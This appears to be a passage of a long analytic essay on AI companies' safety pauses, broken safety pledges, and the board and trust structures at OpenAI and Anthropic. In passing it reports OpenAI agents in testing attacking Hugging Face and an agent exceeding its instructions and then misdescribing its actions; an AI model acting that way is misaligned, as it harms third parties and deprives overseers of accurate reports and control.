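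*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the model as delayed, while other news reports said OpenAI had abandoned it. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a better Astra. OpenAI could probably reuse much of its work on the earlier version. It has not said how much revenue it lost.

I would hesitate to call this a large sacrifice even if the figure were known.

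Concern for product quality could have led to the same decision, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did. The timing also mattered, because a badly behaved release would have come only weeks after the revelations about Hugging Face, and OpenAI's leaders were due at the White House the next day. OpenAI confirmed the decision after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

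### OpenAI's delayed share listing

The day after it shelved the model, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu reported that news of Altman's decision to put off the share listing came out at the same time.

The delay could be expensive. Anthropic raised $81 billion by going public, while OpenAI's private funding round in early November reportedly brought in $11 billion, short of the $30 billion it had sought. But OpenAI's sales were flat, so nobody can tell how much of the difference it gave up for safety.

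A listing delay doesn't stop the training or release of any model. It could make a later halt easier, because a private company doesn't have to explain a bad quarter to public shareholders, but only if Altman uses that freedom.

### What Anthropic did in the autumn

Amodei says Anthropic's embedded evaluators have begun work. In October the company also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. In November, the month of Anthropic's share sale, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company trying to look harmless would not have wanted that published then, though some investors probably saw it as good news.

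Outside assessment takes some staff time at Anthropic and causes the company some embarrassment, but the evaluators cannot stop a training run. Amodei announced further steps on 30 November.

The largest of these sacrifices is probably the delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining. Amodei said that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

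A rough upper limit on the cost comes from assuming that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models. A six-week delay would then leave its revenue, at any later date, where it would otherwise have been six weeks earlier. Six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter:

At 47% growth a quarter: 1 − 1/1.47^(6/13) ≈ 16% less revenue

At 15% growth a quarter: 1 − 1/1.15^(6/13) ≈ 6% less revenue

For a quarter like the last one, with $17 billion in revenue, that is $1 billion to $2.8 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because existing models also bring in new customers, and Anthropic might make up some of the lost time later. Still, this could easily be the most that any AI company has given up by slowing its own training.

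Anthropic had some selfish reasons for the delay. Anyone who stole its weights would have its most valuable product, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But most businesses with that many issues would try to fix them without postponing their next product, so security does not fully explain the delay.

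The company took several other steps:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
- It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.
- It plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

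The limits on internal use are unusual. A company that keeps a model from customers but gives it to its own researchers may speed up development, because the researchers no longer share computing capacity with the public. Delaying internal use removes that advantage. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones has a similar effect, but it is less than a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. He evidently thinks a longer wait would be safer, but won't impose it on Anthropic while its rivals can skip it. He says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

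Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay eleven days after its shares started trading, when the delay had already begun. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. If both delays are real and about the same length, each company has given up less than it would have by waiting alone.

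### Comparing the sacrifices

The table lists what each company held back, and the fourth column gives other motives that might explain it. A company may have had several.

| Episode | How long | Cost, as far as anyone can tell | Another motive that might have been enough | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nine months | Very little | Publicity | Full release |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Almost a year | Perhaps an early lead in chatbots | Too few staff and chips to serve the public | Release |
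| Chinese-controlled customers, 2025 | No end date | Several hundred million dollars | Keeping rivals from copying Claude | Some sales |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | No end date | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other government business | Reputation with staff and customers | Two military uses |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | About two months | Early sales | Fear of lawsuits | General release |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for some runs | $4–15 million for the investigation, plus delays | Fear of lawsuits; keeping researchers | Part of training |
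| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | About a month, until its successor | Some sales | Product quality | Release |
| OpenAI's share listing, 2026 | Until at least 2027 | Possibly billions in new capital | Flat sales | Neither training nor release |
| Anthropic's evaluators, 2026 | Continuing | Staff time | Reputation | Neither training nor release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 2026–27 | At least six weeks | At most about $1–3 billion a quarter | Protecting its weights from theft | One stage of training |
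| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Two weeks for each new frontier model | Some research time | Reputation | Use in improving later models |

The losses that are easiest to confirm came from turning away customers, which did not slow AI development. The pauses that did slow it were short, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much they lost. Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on turning away customers, since it twice gave up business it could have kept. Their records on pausing are closer than their reputations suggest, because OpenAI stopped some of its training in August, when Anthropic was still saying it had no need to.

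None of the companies has yet gone without a leading model long enough for a rival to take its place. Anthropic may soon have to decide whether to risk that. Amodei says he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's safety and security by January. The next six weeks would be a bigger sacrifice than the first six if OpenAI had already resumed training, and Anthropic's new shareholders would be watching its decision.

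## Whether companies have kept their written safety promises

No published rule clearly obliges Amodei to extend the training delay in January. Until February 2026, Anthropic's written policy was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and other AI companies have made similar promises since 2018. A few of these promises would have required a company to stop, while others required it to spend money or computing power, or to tell the public what it was doing.

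### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory, OpenAI published a Charter with perhaps the most generous promise any AI company has made. The promise concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

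OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI for the clause to apply. Anthropic seems the obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI to build AI more responsibly and its models are among the best. But OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI, so no rival is set to build it first. OpenAI can therefore avoid the clause most easily in an even race, which is also when stepping aside would do the most to slow development.

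Altman left the promise out of the new principles that OpenAI published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. That is nearly the opposite of the Charter's idea, which was to let one careful project finish first. Euronews concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. This is probably right as a prediction, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June. (Even a willing company might hesitate, because the mere possibility of antitrust action can deter rival labs from cooperating, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues.)

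### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over four years. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to 20%.

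OpenAI has not published a figure that would show whether it kept its promise. It could argue that the four years run until mid-2027, but that would be a weak defence because it has disbanded the team.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds. A fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and the company has grown enormously since. Suppose that its computing capacity has tripled every year:

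Share of capacity after three years: 20% ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 0.7%

On that assumption, the 5% to 10% of computing that OpenAI moved from training to safety in 2026 is roughly 7 to 14 times what it once promised. Some of that may go to security and monitoring rather than the long-term research the pledge was for. Still, OpenAI seems to have failed to deliver the modest amount it promised and then, after its agents attacked other companies, moved far more to safety without having pledged to.

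### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish what their models could and could not do. These commitments are useful evidence of whether companies do what they sign. But none required a company to hold back a model, so they provide little evidence of whether a company would halt a dangerous technology.

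Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For each of the 16 companies, they searched documents the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if those documents gave enough evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for every company, 480 answers each. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

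The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37%, and Apple, which had signed only months before, scored 13%. The companies that build the most capable models did better than the rest.

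The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. That is partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically; the eight that do make them averaged 84%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was only 34%, and the score for protecting model weights was lower still. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. Eleven companies scored nothing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements, and the remaining two companies can have met no more than one each:

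(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

Weak security would undermine a halt, because a company that stops using a dangerous model has achieved little if somebody else steals it. Companies had promised to protect their model weights, but not to publish how, and some secrecy about security is sensible, so a low score here doesn't prove that security was bad.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. OpenAI ranked first on the basis of documents published before 2025, so its score does not reflect the security warnings that its executives dismissed in 2026. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only Google and Inflection, and not OpenAI or Anthropic, earned the point for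 empowering their trust and safety teams, one of the few requirements that might give staff some power to interfere with a launch.

Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the commitments themselves, which were vague and came with no way to monitor them. They recommend that future promises name the evidence that would count as success and require companies to publish it. (The White House accord of September 2026 seems to share the fault.)

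Later assessments cover companies' safety practices more than their compliance with particular promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight companies. The highest overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its graders may be strict, but the gap between the two grades suggests that the leading companies do better at ordinary safety work than at preparing for the danger that might require them to halt.

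In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models would automate research. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of its report accordingly. This was closer to an audit than a scorecard is, though it covered only one section of one company's report.

### The Seoul promise not to build

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise did not depend on what rivals did. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

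The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, and most of the important ones did. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such a framework, including Anthropic, which published the first. The companies' record on their promise to be open about testing is weaker. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before publishing a safety document about the model, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

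It is much harder to say whether any company would keep the promise not to build. The best test so far is OpenAI's Astra model. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model with "critical" abilities until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needed. In August 2026 it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, but it paused only part of its training and released the model about a month later.

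On a strict reading, OpenAI slowed down when it had promised to halt. OpenAI could answer that it was not sure Astra had reached the critical level, and that it used the time to build the safeguards. It is unclear how much the framework contributed to the slowdown, because the Hugging Face attack in July would probably have led to some pause anyway. Even so, this is the closest a written safety framework has come to making a frontier developer stop.

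### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set "if-then" rules under which a model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause. It later summarized the policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate protection in place.

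#### What happened when the rules applied

The first expensive requirement was ASL-3, a set of safeguards meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put the safeguards into effect in May 2025 and has kept them since. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that check what goes into and comes out of Claude and block dangerous material. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build the safeguards. The written promise worked here even though the classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block innocent customers.

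Anthropic also narrowed the requirement just before it took effect. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the safeguards came into force, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It argued that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to trick the public version of Claude than to steal the weights, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic could have made the argument in 2023, before it faced an approaching deadline that the change made easier to meet.

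Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2024. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Few companies would have admitted a three-day delay, so the log is evidence of some honesty as well as a habit of adjusting the rules.

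#### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

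Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. It dropped the promise to pause and the junior-researcher threshold, keeping only a much higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

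When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests were not enough to show that it was high. Longer studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time researchers finished them, more powerful models were available.
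- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to respond. American politics had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The higher levels might be impossible to meet alone.** The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic would probably need help from the government to achieve it.

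Under its old policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it could not build the required safeguards, and to stay paused until it could. Instead, it treated the likelihood of a long pause as a flaw in the policy. It wrote openly that it was changing the rules "before we reach these higher levels", and said it had rejected the easier option of defining those levels so loosely that it could meet them.

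Anthropic justifies this with Amodei's argument about stopping in general, that a careful company which pauses alone lets careless ones set the pace. The argument is serious, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic also had rivals and made the promise anyway.

#### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's safety rules had always included an exception that let the company loosen them. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, trace how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said that in that case it would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

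So Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came. This would have greatly benefited everyone else, because the company would have had to admit that a particular danger had arrived and that it was going ahead regardless. Williams and Freund warn that a company in that position would be tempted to claim, even falsely, that its own model added little to the risk. They also accept Anthropic's point that a rule that penalizes a company for declaring a model dangerous encourages staff to declare it safe.

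They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer honesty about what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their main complaints are that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, that other companies might now weaken their own promises, and that a company which thinks only collective action will work should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since at least partly addressed the last complaint by proposing a law in November.

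Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reporting that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. In a second post, he adds that people had relied on Anthropic's commitments when making important decisions. For example, an engineer who joined because they believed the company would pause can't easily take back two years of work on Claude. The exception in the small print is a good defence against a charge of breaking a contract, but a weaker one against a charge of misleading people.

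#### What the new promises require

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

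Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Three companies might build equally dangerous models in the same month. Two might have good plans for containing the risk but need six months to carry them out, while the third has no plan. Anthropic's rule would not require either careful company to wait, because neither is in the lead and not all of their competitors are safe.

Both promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has redefined that term twice since February. In April it specified that overall AI progress must double in speed, and that doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough. In July it added, in version 3.4 of the policy, that the threshold would not be crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. The company reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating.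 It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Under the July wording, that would not be enough by itself to cross the threshold. But Amodei has written that AI as a whole has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, which is much closer to what the threshold describes. Even if Anthropic decides that a model has crossed it, the company will have to delay only if it is well ahead or all its close competitors are careful.

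Companies have kept their newer, softer promises fairly well. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, and a long one from August 2026 covers models used inside the company as well as those on sale. It has also published a list of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. It promised to build an automated system that could find ways round its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined, and finished it in October 2026, almost three months early.

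Anthropic's record has two blemishes. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* (2026) argues that the company was required to publish an updated assessment earlier than it did, because its partners had Claude Mythos well before the announcement on 7 April. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able since April to request an outside review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

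### Promises that weaken when rivals are careless

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied their safeguards to rivals' behaviour before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The table compares the clauses.

| Framework | When the company may do less | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed or is about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Press the American government for regulation |
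| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It can confirm that a rival has built or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It is not clearly in the lead, and at least one close rival lacks strong safeguards | Publish its assessment of the risk |

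Google DeepMind's version is the loosest. It wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", without saying how many organisations or who would check. OpenAI's is the most careful, because the company must have proof and must tell the public. But its safeguards need only stay stronger than the rival's. If the rival's safeguards rate 50 on some scale and OpenAI's rate 90, OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 51. The requirement not to raise the overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met it.

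These clauses are hard to reconcile with the same companies' promise in Seoul not to build a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits, whatever others did. The companies could argue that a rival's dangerous model changes how much extra risk is intolerable, so they are only moving the threshold. That would fit the wording of the Seoul promise, but a limit that rises when a competitor ignores it would not stop any company in a race.

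### Which promises lasted

| Promise | What it demanded | What became of it | When the company changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Stop competing and help a rival | Never used; missing from the 2026 principles | Before any rival clearly qualified |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had at the time | Apparently not delivered | While the promise applied |
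| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing, security and openness | Partly kept, with an average score of 53% | No rewrite |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2023 | Build protection against weapons misuse | Kept, with a narrower security standard | Eight days before they took effect |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Stop if safeguards fell behind | Dropped | Before it applied, as the thresholds came closer |
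| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework; do not build if the risk is too high | Most leading companies published; the second part is largely untested | Some companies added exceptions for rivals |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Halt a model with critical abilities | Partial pause, then release | No known rewrite before the pause |

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish something, run tests, and build safeguards they could afford. They have usually changed their promises to stop before those promises could take effect. The main exception is OpenAI's pause over Astra, which lasted weeks.

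Critics of the industry such as Coxon and Karpf would expect a company to loosen a rule shortly before it would have to stop, and Anthropic's February rewrite fits that pattern fairly well, though not perfectly. The threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out required a detailed explanation, not a pause, and the levels that might have forced a long pause were further off. Anthropic also announced the change and published its reasons, while OpenAI let the computing pledge lapse without saying so. Because Anthropic's revision was public, outsiders could argue with it, and it did some damage to the company's reputation.

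Anthropic's later conduct complicates the critics' case. Nine months after it gave up its duty to pause, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as saying that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". OpenAI likewise devoted far more computing power to safety in 2026 than the amount it had failed to provide in 2023. So whether a company has promised in writing to hold back doesn't reliably predict whether it will.

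Restraint of this kind depends on what the chief executive thinks at the time, so employees, rivals and governments can't plan around it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets those requirements through a separate document and can still rewrite its voluntary policy with its board's approval. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the steps he announced in November. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December, the July version was still in force, and it predates the company's 14-day wait.

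## Whether boards, trusts and investors let leaders stop

Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary safety policy whenever its board agrees, so it matters who sits on the board and who can replace the directors. The same is true of its rivals. The questions are whether a chief executive could halt a profitable model without losing his job, and whether anyone could force him to halt a dangerous one.

### The five days when OpenAI's board removed Altman

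In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that people should not trust any one person with AI. He added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him five months later.

In November 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, and OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

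Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman did not regain his board seat until March.

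The directors gave in, though no court had overturned Altman's dismissal, because OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could all move to a company that already had the computing power they needed. The employees also had money at stake, since the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But many were also loyal to Altman, and the board had hardly explained itself, so it is impossible to tell how much the money mattered.

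The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board and concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so it was not a failed attempt to halt a dangerous model. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Directors who showed the staff alarming test results might get far more support than those who complained vaguely about candour. Employees would also probably accept a delayed product more readily than the loss of a popular boss.

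The dispute was still connected to safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. If Toner is right, a board with full power to halt a model could still have failed to learn in time that it should.

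### What OpenAI's Foundation can do now

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. But only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change, so OpenAI gave them written undertakings. Several concern safety:

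- When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order protective measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.
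- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

On paper, no other frontier developer has given outsiders this much power over a release. The commitments also protect a cautious chief executive. If Altman halted a model for safety reasons, an investor would have little basis to complain that the directors had neglected profits, because the directors had promised the state that they would put safety ahead of profits.

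However, the committee's clearest power is over releases. Blocking a release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops its models.

Another weakness is that the two boards overlap. When OpenAI reorganised, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on the company's board. Even so, if the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for ignoring a danger, most of those voting could be judging themselves. An attorney general would be more independent, but a lawsuit can take months.

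OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but there was no sign that Altman had wanted to release it, so the decision does not settle whether the committee would overrule a chief executive who wanted to go ahead with a release.

### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic has divided control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. The Trust holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders jointly hold another that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share carries any right to profits.

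This gives Amodei a lot of protection if he wants to halt a model. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers cannot outvote the founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Trust's directors could still dismiss Amodei, but they would be unlikely to dismiss him for being too careful.

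Amodei needs the other founders because if most of them cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A bitter split over a halt could therefore give outside investors a say in choosing some directors, though not in the decision about the model.

#### How the Trust could force a halt

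Anthropic calls the Trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. To stop a model that Amodei wanted to continue, they would have to work through the board:

1. The trustees learn that the model is dangerous.
2. They urge the directors they have chosen to stop it.
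3. If those directors refuse, the trustees replace them.
4. The new majority orders Amodei to stop, and dismisses him if he won't.
5. Anthropic's staff obey the board.

OpenAI's directors had the votes for the fourth step in 2023 but could not get past the fifth. Anthropic's trustees might not get that far. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the four seats they fill on the seven-member board was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. If the board had split along those lines over halting a model, Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

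The rules that loops described predate the share sale, and the Trust can solve the problem by filling the empty seat. But under the registration statement, the Trust gets a majority of the *authorized* seats, and it has a majority of the votes only if those seats are filled.

The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. The company must notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The examples loops gives do not include training a model or using it internally. The trustees did not use their power to request an outside review of the August risk report.

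Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in late October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In a crisis, experience of making unpopular decisions might matter more than technical knowledge, provided the trustees had independent experts to advise them.

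#### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. Before the share sale, loops found no such override in Anthropic's charter and concluded that it must be in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the Trust could also block important company decisions, again under undisclosed terms.

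Four days later Anthropic filed its registration statement, from which Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few specified matters. So the trustees probably could not maintain a halt if the founders and staff united against it. They could still cause a delay, and an attempt to overrule them would be hard to hide. Employees who shared Coxon's fears might also deny the founders the votes they needed.

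#### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It does not promise that safety will always come first. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern.

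Other parts of the filing suggest the opposite. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic admits that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their abilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and believes Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also thinks the company plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

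Anthropic's filing warned investors that it might stop or carry on. This gives the company some legal protection either way, so the filing is a poor guide to what it will do. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would host evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. A month later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait.

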